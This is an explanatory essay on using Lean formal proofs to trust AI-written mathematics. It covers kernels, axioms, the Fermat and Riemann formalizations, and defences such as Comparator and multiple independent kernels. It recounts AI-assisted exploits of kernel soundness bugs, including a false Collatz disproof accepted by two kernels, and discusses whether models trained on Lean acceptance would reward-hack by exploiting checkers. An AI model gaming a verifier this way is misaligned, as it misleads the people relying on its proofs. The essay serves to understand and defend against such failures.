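# Machine-checkable proofs and empirical theories as grounds for trusting AI output

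## How can a proof be trusted without trusting whoever wrote it?

A formal proof spells out every step of a mathematical argument so that a computer program can check each one against fixed rules of logic. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked on formal proofs since the late 1960s, and for most of that time they wrote them slowly by hand, but AI systems now write them in bulk. A person who cannot judge whether an AI system is honest or competent can still accept a theorem from it if a small program has checked the proof. AI systems also propose empirical theories, which are general claims about the world that observation supports or refutes. No program can fully check these, because they depend on measurements, assumptions and cases that nobody has looked at yet. How much of people's confidence in formal proofs can extend to such theories depends on where that confidence comes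 from.

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics: no researcher can personally verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians rely on papers by people they know and on journals they respect. Checking proofs closely takes a lot of work, as the history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. The theorem says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 wrong proofs in its first year. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof in June 1993, reviewers worked on it for two months before a question from one of them exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to close. AI makes it even harder for reviewers to keep up. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) point out in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*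 that an argument an AI system generates in minutes may take an expert days to examine.

### Proposer, checker and certificate

Someone who knows no shortcut can find the factors of 8,051 by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and 22 of them fail before 83 works. Once the pair 83 and 97 is known, one multiplication confirms that 8,051 = 83 × 97. This check is equally reliable whether the pair came from a number theorist, a stranger or a program known to make things up.

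The proposer is the person or system that makes the claim. The checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects the claim without relying on the proposer's honesty or skill. The certificate, here the pair of factors, is what the proposer supplies so that the checker can confirm the claim mechanically.

The arrangement works because the check covers the whole claim, takes far less work than the discovery did, and uses nothing from the proposer except the certificate. Each of these conditions can fail, even with small numbers. Suppose the proposer says that 83 and 97 are the *prime* factors of 8,051. Multiplying them no longer checks the whole claim, since 4 and 6 would pass the same test as the prime factors of 24. The checker must also confirm that 83 and 97 are prime, which takes a few more divisions.

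Or suppose the proposer says that 8,053 is prime and truthfully reports that it tried all 24 primes that could divide it and none did. This report isn't a certificate, because the checker must either trust the proposer or redo the 24 divisions, which takes as much work as the original search. Number theorists had to invent compact certificates for large primes.

The difference between the two numbers applies more generally. When a claim says that something exists, the thing itself is often an obvious certificate, but a claim that nothing of some kind exists, or that every case obeys a rule, needs an argument. Formal proof turns that argument into a certificate. For example, no list of failed attempts to find a, b and c could establish Fermat's Last Theorem, so it needs an argument.

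### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write definitions, statements and proofs so that a computer can check them. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), and most AI work on formal proof uses it too. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to its reference manual, the aim was to combine a "small, independently-implementable logical kernel" with convenient automation.

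Every expression in Lean has a type, written after a colon, so `3 : Nat` means that 3 is a natural number. Programmers use types to prevent errors such as adding a number to a name. Lean also treats each proposition as a type whose terms are its proofs, so `t : p` means "t is a proof of p". To check whether t proves p, a program only has to work out the type of t, which is a routine computation.

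Lean's tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* suggests picturing a true proposition as a type with something in it and a false proposition as an empty type. Nobody can produce a term of an empty type, however ingenious they are.

Compound statements get types to match. A proof of p → q ("if p, then q") is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof of p ∧ q ("p and q") is a pair, made of a proof of p followed by a proof of q. That is enough to read a complete theorem:

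```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The words `theorem swap` name the result so that later proofs can cite it. `(p q : Prop)` introduces two propositions without assuming anything about them, so the theorem holds for any two propositions. The claim after the next colon is that if p and q, then q and p. `:=` ends the statement, and everything after it is the certificate.

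The certificate is a function. It begins with `fun h =>`, which means "given a proof h". The statement fixes what h must be, a proof of p ∧ q, and so a pair. The expression `h.1` takes out the left half of the pair and `h.2` the right half, and the angle brackets build a new pair from the two. The type of the whole comes from the types of the pieces:

| Expression | Its type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
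| `h` | p ∧ q | the function takes it as input |
| `h.2` | q | right half of `h` |
| `h.1` | p | left half of `h` |
| `⟨h.2, h.1⟩` | q ∧ p | a pair with q on the left and p on the right |
| `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩` | p ∧ q → q ∧ p | a function from the input to that pair |

The type in the last row matches the statement, and Lean accepts the theorem.

Now write `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead. The left place of the new pair needs a proof of q, because the statement promises q ∧ p, and `h.1` is a proof of p. The types differ, and Lean rejects the proof. A reader in a hurry might wave the slip through, on the grounds that "p and q" and "q and p" are true in exactly the same cases. But that is what the theorem is supposed to establish, and Lean gives no credit for it in advance. (The rejected term is a perfectly good proof of something else, the useless theorem that p ∧ q implies p ∧ q.)

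People rarely write long proofs directly as terms. Lean users mostly write tactics, commands that build the term piece by piece while the screen shows what remains to be proved. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026) includes a proof that the square of an odd number is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. Given such a k for n, the proof has to supply another for n², and the script gives 2k² + 2k. This works because (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, and an arithmetic tactic fills in the algebra. The paper also includes a deliberately wrong proof that 3 is odd, using k = 2. Lean rejects it because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

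Tactics can be arbitrarily complicated or badly written, but each has to produce a term, which Lean then checks. Lean's manual therefore states that bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system. At worst, a broken tactic fails to find a proof. The same is true of an AI system that searches for proofs. It may copy from a textbook, guess, or try thousands of variants until one compiles, and none of this affects whether the resulting term is valid. Krippendorf and colleagues conclude that once someone has faithfully formalized the intended claim and Lean has checked its proof, confidence in the reasoning need not depend on how reliable the AI system was.

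Lean's final check is done by its kernel, a small program on which the guarantee depends. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, describes the decisive step. For each theorem, the kernel works out the type of the proof term and tests whether that type equals the stated theorem by definition, which means after unfolding definitions and carrying out computations, as 2 + 2 equals 4. The editor, the notation, the tactics and any AI system that drives them only produce the term. The kernel never receives `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, because the front end, which translates users' text into the kernel's plainer language, stops at the mismatch first.

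A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, if it writes out each proof in a small core language that an independent checker can read. It can use any method to find the proof. Lean users, for example, can export a proof to a file and run somebody else's checker on it. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative to the official kernel of Lean 4. This checker runs 20% to 50% slower than the original but can still verify all of Lean's main mathematical library. Kernels have had bugs, so a second check by a program that different people wrote is worth the extra time.

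The trusted base of a checked result is everything a person must believe in order to believe the result. For `swap`, that means the consistency of Lean's logic, the correctness of the kernel, a computer that ran the kernel faithfully, and a statement that means what the reader takes it to mean. It does not include the proposer. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner as some reassurance about the logic. The paper translates in both directions between the standard axioms of set theory and a close relative of Lean's type theory, using some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. Anyone who already accepts ordinary mathematics therefore takes on little further risk by accepting Lean's logic.

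### Axioms, gaps and Mathlib

Proofs in Lean start from axioms. An axiom is a constant that a user declares to have a certain type. If that type is a proposition, the declaration counts as a proof of it, with no justification required. Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the manual, shows the danger with a two-line example. The first line declares an axiom of type `False`, the proposition that has no proofs, and the second derives 2 = 5, since anything follows from a contradiction. Lean accepts both lines, and it cannot check in general whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. It does, however, record which axioms each proof uses.

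Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, just as 1/2 and 2/4 are one fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. The rule that every proposition is either true or false also rests on these axioms, which is one reason mathematicians seldom do without them.

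The placeholder `sorry` also works through an axiom, `sorryAx`, which proves anything. A user who cannot yet prove a step writes `sorry` in its place, and Lean issues a warning and carries on as if the step had a proof. This is useful for work in progress because people can outline a long argument and fill the gaps later or leave them to collaborators. But it also means that a file can compile and prove nothing. The gap can be easy to miss, because if theorem B cites theorem A and the whole proof of A is `sorry`, the editor still marks B with two blue ticks, its sign of success. Lean's manual includes a warning about this.

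The command `#print axioms` reveals such gaps by listing every axiom that a theorem's proof depends on, directly or through the results it cites. It lists none for `swap` and `sorryAx` for theorem B. For a finished theorem of ordinary mathematics, it should list nothing beyond the three standard axioms. A dishonest proposer can use subtler methods than `sorry`, and the manual prescribes stronger tests for proofs from people or programs that might try to mislead, including AI systems whose output nobody has reviewed.

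Almost all proofs build on earlier results instead of starting from the axioms. They cite Mathlib, a shared library that Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. For example, a proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound in algebra and analysis, can cite it from Mathlib by name. Krippendorf and colleagues report that on 24 September 2026 the library had 289,120 theorems and 137,019 definitions from 772 contributors, and Hales puts it at 2.5 million lines of code. In May it had a little over 270,000 theorems.

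Citing Mathlib's theorems adds nothing to the trusted base, because the kernel has checked them too. But the kernel doesn't check whether a definition matches the intended concept, so a theorem about prime numbers could pass with the wrong definition of "prime" in its statement. Mathlib's contributors therefore review one another's additions as well as compiling them, and users rely heavily on this review when a theorem's statement uses the library's definitions.

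### From Automath to Fermat

The idea is almost half a century older than Lean. In 1967, in Eindhoven, de Bruijn began work on Automath, a language in which people could write whole mathematical arguments for a computer to check. He wanted the checking program to be small and simple enough that others could understand it and write their own. Many other systems followed, including Mizar, Isabelle, HOL Light and Coq (now Rocq). They stayed at the margins of mathematics because formalization, the work of writing a statement or argument in the language of a proof assistant, was laborious. It meant supplying every step that a paper proof leaves to the reader.

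The Kepler conjecture became the standard example of how much work a formal proof can take. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations, and the journal's referees could not certify all of it after years of work. Hales then organized a formal proof, which by his account took about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines.

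In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked the Lean community to check one of his own proofs, about which he still had small doubts. A team led by Johan Commelin found that it needed only minor corrections. De Moura notes that the team verified the proof, and even simplified it, without fully understanding it. A referee reading the paper in the ordinary way would have needed to understand the proof fully to verify it.

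In 2026 AI took over much of the labour of formalization, a practice called autoformalization. Hales lists several milestones, including a March proof by the company Math Inc. about the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions. The proof was at first about 500,000 lines long, as long as the Kepler proof, and was later pruned to about 200,000.

Then, on 4 September, Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which agents running its model Claude had written in eleven days in August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof has about 13 million lines, over five times the size of Mathlib, with 29,511 theorems leading up to the final one. People on the team occasionally commented on priorities and offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal.

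*AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) introduces the result by comparing it with the Kepler proof. The comparison is natural, but the line counts exaggerate the contrast. Claude's assessment of the finished code, which Anthropic requested, was unflattering. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and about a fifth of the lines are verbatim copies. About 2.5 million lines are generated boilerplate. The time taken is a more telling comparison. The Kepler proof took twenty work-years and the Fermat proof took eleven days, though dozens of agents worked on it in parallel.

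The record of the run is also a fair test of the central claim about trust, because the agents were often wrong. They wrote lemmas that were false as stated and planned approaches that failed. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent discovered that it had earlier approved a false lemma, after cancelling a map on a side where that was not valid. Another agent had objected. Mistakes like these slowed the work, but they could not get into the final theorem, since a false lemma has no proof for the kernel to accept.

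The platform the agents worked on marked the theorem as proved after compiling each proof separately and taking the results it cited for granted. The team did not treat the agents' excitement as evidence. Over the next two days, they recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source and then built them as a single project, which fails to build if the final theorem depends on any axiom other than Lean's three standard ones or if a `sorry` remains anywhere. They then ran nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, with small patches for speed, and it accepted every declaration.

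Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London was not inclined to believe the proof when he first heard of it. He had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize a large part of the same theorem by a different route. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he recalls that the email about the proof reached him at a music festival and that he took its sender, whom he had never heard of, for a crank. He describes his attempts to check the code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He put it in a sandbox, in case it did something harmful, and his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled and passed his tests. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

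The episode concerns two of the conditions for trusting a proof without knowing its author, namely the effort of checking and the checker's independence. A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores, or roughly 560 hours on a single core. The search behind it took eleven days and about six billion tokens (fragments of words) of model output. Checking the proof still took much less work than finding it, but was no longer practical on a laptop. Buzzard ran his check on hardware the proposer had lent him, which strictly speaking breaks the rule that a checker should use nothing from the proposer except the certificate. This is easy to fix, because the code is public and anyone with a comparable machine can rerun the check.

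Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he says mathematicians learn essentially nothing about the theorem from the new proof. For him the news was the speed, which makes it feasible to check current research routinely. The proof teaches little else. It was released without comments, and according to its documentation, nobody has refereed it as mathematics. A checker doesn't measure insight or interest, and Lean will also certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarked to the Simons Foundation.

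### Verification and validation

A kernel only does verification, which means checking that a conclusion follows from stated definitions and assumptions. Validation is the separate job of judging whether those definitions and assumptions express what their author meant and describe the real system. For example, Krippendorf and colleagues define a particle in Lean as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is greater than zero. They define its kinetic energy as ½mv² and prove that the energy is never negative. The kernel checks that proof completely, but it can't check whether ½mv² is the right formula for a given particle, and the formula is wrong for a particle moving at close to the speed of light. Pure mathematics needs validation too, because a formal statement can differ from the theorem people have in mind, but a competent reader can in principle settle that by studying the definitions.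 Validating a claim about the physical world also requires measurements.

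## Can an AI get a false proof past the checker?

In July 2026 two kernels accepted a false proof that an AI system had helped to write. The proof concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. From 6, for example, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean project that appeared to disprove this. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did a week-old copy of nanoda, the independent kernel that Anthropic's team later ran on its Fermat proof. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to the way the official kernel handled one complicated kind of data type. The kernel never checked certain parts of such a definition, so an expression of the wrong type there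 could lead to a proof of `False`, from which anything follows. This was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the project to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

Nanoda failed because of an unrelated bug, which its users had learned of and fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. It did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but the false proof put an expression there that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. De Moura writes that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Lean4lean, Carneiro's alternative kernel, had the same bug as the official one because he had ported that part of the official code.

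Ordinary Lean text could not trigger the bug, since the front end catches the error first. But Lean also lets users write programs that extend the language, and such a program can send a definition directly to the kernel. De Moura calls proposals to restrict these programs misguided, because an attacker could just as well forge Lean's compiled files or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject invalid definitions itself, since anything outside it may be under an attacker's control.

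### The bug hunts of 2026

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a false statement. Such bugs used to be rare. Carneiro notes that nobody ever reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. AI models then became good at finding them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) records that Lean's developers fixed another kernel bug six days before the Collatz repair. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Other proof assistants had kernel bugs too, including seven that people working with Claude found in Rocq.

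Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for mistakes in the Lean kernel. By 1 August it had found several more, and nanoda caught all of them. The search continued, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes a further batch that was fixed in a release three weeks later.

One of these bugs came from a shortcut in which the kernel stored the equalities it had found and combined them, so that if a equals b and b equals c, it inferred that a equals c. This inference is valid in mathematics, but the kernel's equality test is deliberately incomplete and sometimes fails to recognize equal expressions. The shortcut therefore made the result of one test depend on which tests had run before. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits for this flaw, and nanoda rejected both.

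A flaw in how the kernel recognized propositions was more worrying. When the kernel could not determine whether an expression was a proposition, it treated the expression as a non-proposition instead of stopping with an error, which could allow a proof of `False`. Nanoda accepted the same bogus proof. The developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug. They also found that another file in the official kernel still contained the faulty test, and fixed it there too.

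The August release also dealt with faults in code the kernel depends on. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Old versions of GMP, the library Lean uses for very large numbers, could give wrong results in rare cases.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits got Lean 4.33.1 to show success ticks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that the fault lay in a low-level function for cutting up strings of text, so even a flawless kernel would not have prevented the failure.

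### Checking the proof somewhere else

Compiling a Lean file can run any code its author put in it, including code that tampers with Lean itself. The standard defence is to compile the file in a sandbox, which limits what the code can access, and then export the finished proof as plain data. A kernel in a separate process checks this data without running the author's code.

This protects against the bug Hulin found, which needed hostile code in the same process as the kernel. But it does not stop the Collatz exploit, because the bad definition survives the export and causes the official kernel to accept a false proof wherever it runs.

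Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging proofs from strangers, builds on this procedure. The person who wants a proof writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves its proof as `sorry`. The proposer supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator then works in four steps:

1. It compiles both files in a sandbox and exports them.
2. It compares the two statements, including every definition they use, directly or indirectly.
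3. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's standard three.
4. It runs the exported proof through the official kernel, and through other kernels if the user asks for them.

The comparison in step 2 stops a proposer from changing the notation or a definition so that an easy theorem looks like the hard one. Comparator requires that the user not compile the solution beforehand, because the solution could then alter the challenge. Lean's manual calls Comparator the "gold standard" and recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious.

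Since October, `lake check` has provided a simpler way to recheck a whole project. It exports the project and runs a stripped-down version of the official kernel on it in a sandbox. The `--paranoid` option adds nanoda, lean4lean, two newer kernels called con-leche and con-ron, and a copy of the official kernel that halts when its memory becomes corrupted. The ordinary kernel might continue and give a wrong answer.

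### Why two kernels are not a million times safer

Suppose that each of two kernels wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand. Multiplying the two chances suggests that both will accept a false proof only once in a million times. The correct formula is

P(A and B accept) = P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given that A accepts)

and the last term equals one in a thousand only if the kernels fail independently. Lean4lean did not fail independently of the official kernel in July, because it shared the design. Nanoda is a separate program in a different language, but in August it too accepted the official kernel's bogus proof. Programmers who implement the same rules can stumble at the same difficult places.

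A proposer that searches for flaws undermines the calculation even when the kernels' bugs are independent. One in a thousand is the chance that a kernel accepts a false proof picked at random, but a determined proposer discards the proofs that fail and submits one that passes. The calculation should therefore use the chance that a kernel contains any bug the proposer can find. If that chance is one in ten for each kernel in a given month, the chance for both is one in a hundred, ten thousand times the original estimate. The proposer still has to build a single proof that exploits both bugs, as the Collatz proof did.

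Comparator's documentation more carefully claims that, with nanoda switched on, the user need only assume that one of the two kernels is correct. In July neither kernel was correct, and the bug could be exploited even through Comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) therefore advised users to update nanoda as well as Lean.

Defenders gain an advantage over time because an exported proof stays the same while the kernels improve, and anyone can recheck it later. An up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz proof on the day it appeared. Each additional kernel is also one more program that the proposer has to get the same proof past.

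The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test bench meant to encourage people to write more checkers. In a November 2026 round, it tested 36 checkers, including one in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof. The current official kernel made no mistakes, but the tests include exploits that worked on earlier versions, so a perfect score mostly rules out known bugs.

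### A kernel with a proof of its own

Joachim Breitner works at the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he describes trying to build a checker that provably never accepts a false statement. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in set theory. The result was too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it. But the project produced a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated data types from a few basic ones, and this tool also caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits.

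Con-leche came out of the same effort. It has a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept, instead of justifying every step as it goes. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) explains that "consistent" here means that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory.

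In such a model, each type stands for a set, and each term stands for a member of its type's set. `False`, the type with no proofs, stands for the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, that proof would have to stand for a member of the empty set, which has no members.

The argument assumes that the set theory used to build the model is consistent. Carneiro's earlier work on Lean's logic, which con-leche's proof follows, used the standard axioms plus the assumption that inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sets so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

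The proof about con-leche also looks circular, because the official Lean kernel checked it and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through. Other kernels can check the proof too, since it is an ordinary Lean proof. The Arena includes con-leche among its large valid test cases, and nanoda accepts it.

The proof covers con-leche's source code, but a computer runs a compiled version. Lean's compiler could introduce an error, and so could its runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and large numbers. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. This second kernel, con-ron, depends on Rust's compiler and runtime instead of Lean's, and the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both. Running both kernels does not protect against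 a mistake in the proof about con-leche, because con-ron would inherit it.

Con-leche's guarantee does not slow it down. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is 1/2.

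More depended on the checkers here than with Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles had already proved. There was no other known proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and people could not yet follow the new one. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo began a guide to it, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By 22 November the guide had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

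Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted, so the reviewers could write a challenge file that imported nothing else. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the exported proof and a running record of his tests. The main results in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, were these:

| Checker | Result on 20 November |
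|---|---|
| Official kernel, file by file | accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | accepted the full export in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest version | accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | accepted all files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | declined to judge |

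The older versions declined because they did not support one data type in the proof. Declining is not rejecting, but it means a verified kernel can be safe and still be unable to give an answer. Con-leche also used its own implementation of Comparator's matching step to compare the challenge with Alpöge's theorems, and they agreed.

These extra checks mattered because the project used Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with the fault that Trail of Bits had exploited, so a clean compile alone could not have established that the proof was correct. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified both the theorem's statement and its proof as correct. By then con-ron and several other independent checkers had also accepted the proof.

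Claude helped to find the proof and also wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This seems to break the rule that a checker should not rely on the proposer, but the concern is weak for con-leche, because confidence in it comes from a proof that other programs can check, and Chris Bailey's nanoda gave the same result.

The test reports are more vulnerable to falsification, since a log entry of "accepted" is not a certificate. But Sutherland posted the exported file, which unpacks to about 62 gigabytes, and the commands for rechecking it. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people also compiled the source themselves and obtained the same export.

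### Would a model cheat without being asked?

If reinforcement learning rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, an exploit scores as well as a genuine proof, and for a very hard theorem it may be easier to find. Training could then teach the model to look for exploits. On Xena, Buzzard considers it too pessimistic to conclude that we learn little from Lean verification, provided that people run the right tests. Sceptics draw that conclusion because Lean has had a soundness bug and they expect AI systems to "reward hack", or game their scoring.

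Breitner, writing in December, calls the worry theoretical. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, though he has seen publicity stunts in which someone made an agent look sneaky. He reviews repairs to the kernel, so he is well placed to notice such attempts in public proofs, but he is less likely to know what happens inside AI companies' training runs, where the incentive to cheat is strongest. His report is therefore better evidence about published proofs than about what future models will learn.

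Someone deciding whether to accept a proof does not need to settle this dispute, because the same precautions apply whether a system exploits a kernel bug deliberately or by accident. A system that tries thousands of variants and keeps whatever passes could find such a bug without aiming for one.

### What remains in the trusted base

A reader who runs Comparator with several up-to-date kernels does not have to trust the proposer, but still has to trust the following:

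- **Lean's logic.** For any proof that con-leche accepts, its consistency proof reduces this to the consistency of a strong set theory.
- **At least one of the kernels.** No single false proof may exploit bugs in all of them at once.
- **The tools around the kernels.** The sandbox has to contain hostile code, and the exporter and Comparator have to handle the statement correctly.
- **Compilers, operating systems and hardware.** Using different languages and machines makes a shared fault less likely.
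- **Other people's reports,** unless the reader repeats the check. This is getting harder: one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura warns that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to such sizes.
- **The challenge file.** A person still has to judge whether its statement and the definitions it imports mean what they are supposed to.

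## Does a checked theorem say what people take it to say?

A kernel checks a statement written in Lean, but most people who hear about the result know it only as a sentence in English. The two can differ without anyone noticing. On Xena, Buzzard gives a faulty attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which is equivalent to this one:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
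```

The second line means that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n > 2. The code compiles because `def` names a proposition without asserting that it is true. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the proposition is false. The correct version requires a, b and c to be positive.

Someone would probably notice this mistake, because anyone who tried to prove the statement would get stuck. A misstated theorem does more damage when it is true and easy to prove. Suppose the author had added the missing condition but also, by mistake, required c to be smaller than a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ would always be greater than cⁿ, which takes only a few lines of algebra to prove, and the kernel would accept those lines as a proof of `FermatsLastTheorem`.

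### Four questions about a Lean proof

Buzzard recommends four questions for anyone who hears that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it, particularly if AI wrote the code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated, using only the standard axioms?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in the official kernel, or do other kernels accept the proof too?

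Software can answer everything on this list except whether the statements match. But a project can compile without Lean ever checking the file that contains the main theorem, as the guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* note.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small trial of the four questions. In November 2026, the AI agents that write the website applied the questions to the 26 Lean files behind its pages. A newer version of Lean had broken two of the files. After repairs, six kernels accepted all 26. Yet thirteen statements on the site had claimed more than the files proved, and the agents listed twenty more for later attention. Running more kernels would not have found any of the overstatements. The counts are only indicative, because AI agents also did the reading.

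### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had cautioned in notes accompanying the release that some results without a formalization might contain mistakes (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

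Buzzard says that around 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, which would be about 325, but he also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code. The manuscripts cover only 372 results, many of which have more than one manuscript, so the 290 is most likely a count of results. If so, more than three quarters of the results have some Lean code.

For around 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive in itself. But someone who sees a paper on Lech's conjecture next to a Lean project that compiles could easily conclude that Lean had checked a proof of the conjecture. For many of the other papers, nobody had worked through all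 four questions by mid-November, though Buzzard had no reason to think that any would fail.

The three withdrawn papers contained a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. A kernel is good at catching wrong signs, but these papers are weak evidence that formalization helps. If they shared one error, they count as a single mistake, and because 55% of all the papers had no Lean code, a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would probably have been in one without it anyway.

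### A statement 5,600 lines long

An expert can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem at a glance because Mathlib already defines everything in it. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to state. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, roughly as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem says that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. To state it in Lean, someone has to define each family and each exception.

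The company Axiom recently announced a formally verified proof. Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups, so Axiom's statement uses definitions from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

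He thinks that by far the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But a successful proof does not rule out every mistake. If the theorem is only that each finite simple group appears on the list, it stays true when the list contains an entry that does not belong there.

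An unproved conjecture lacks even this support. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, for example, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

### What Lean established about Navier–Stokes

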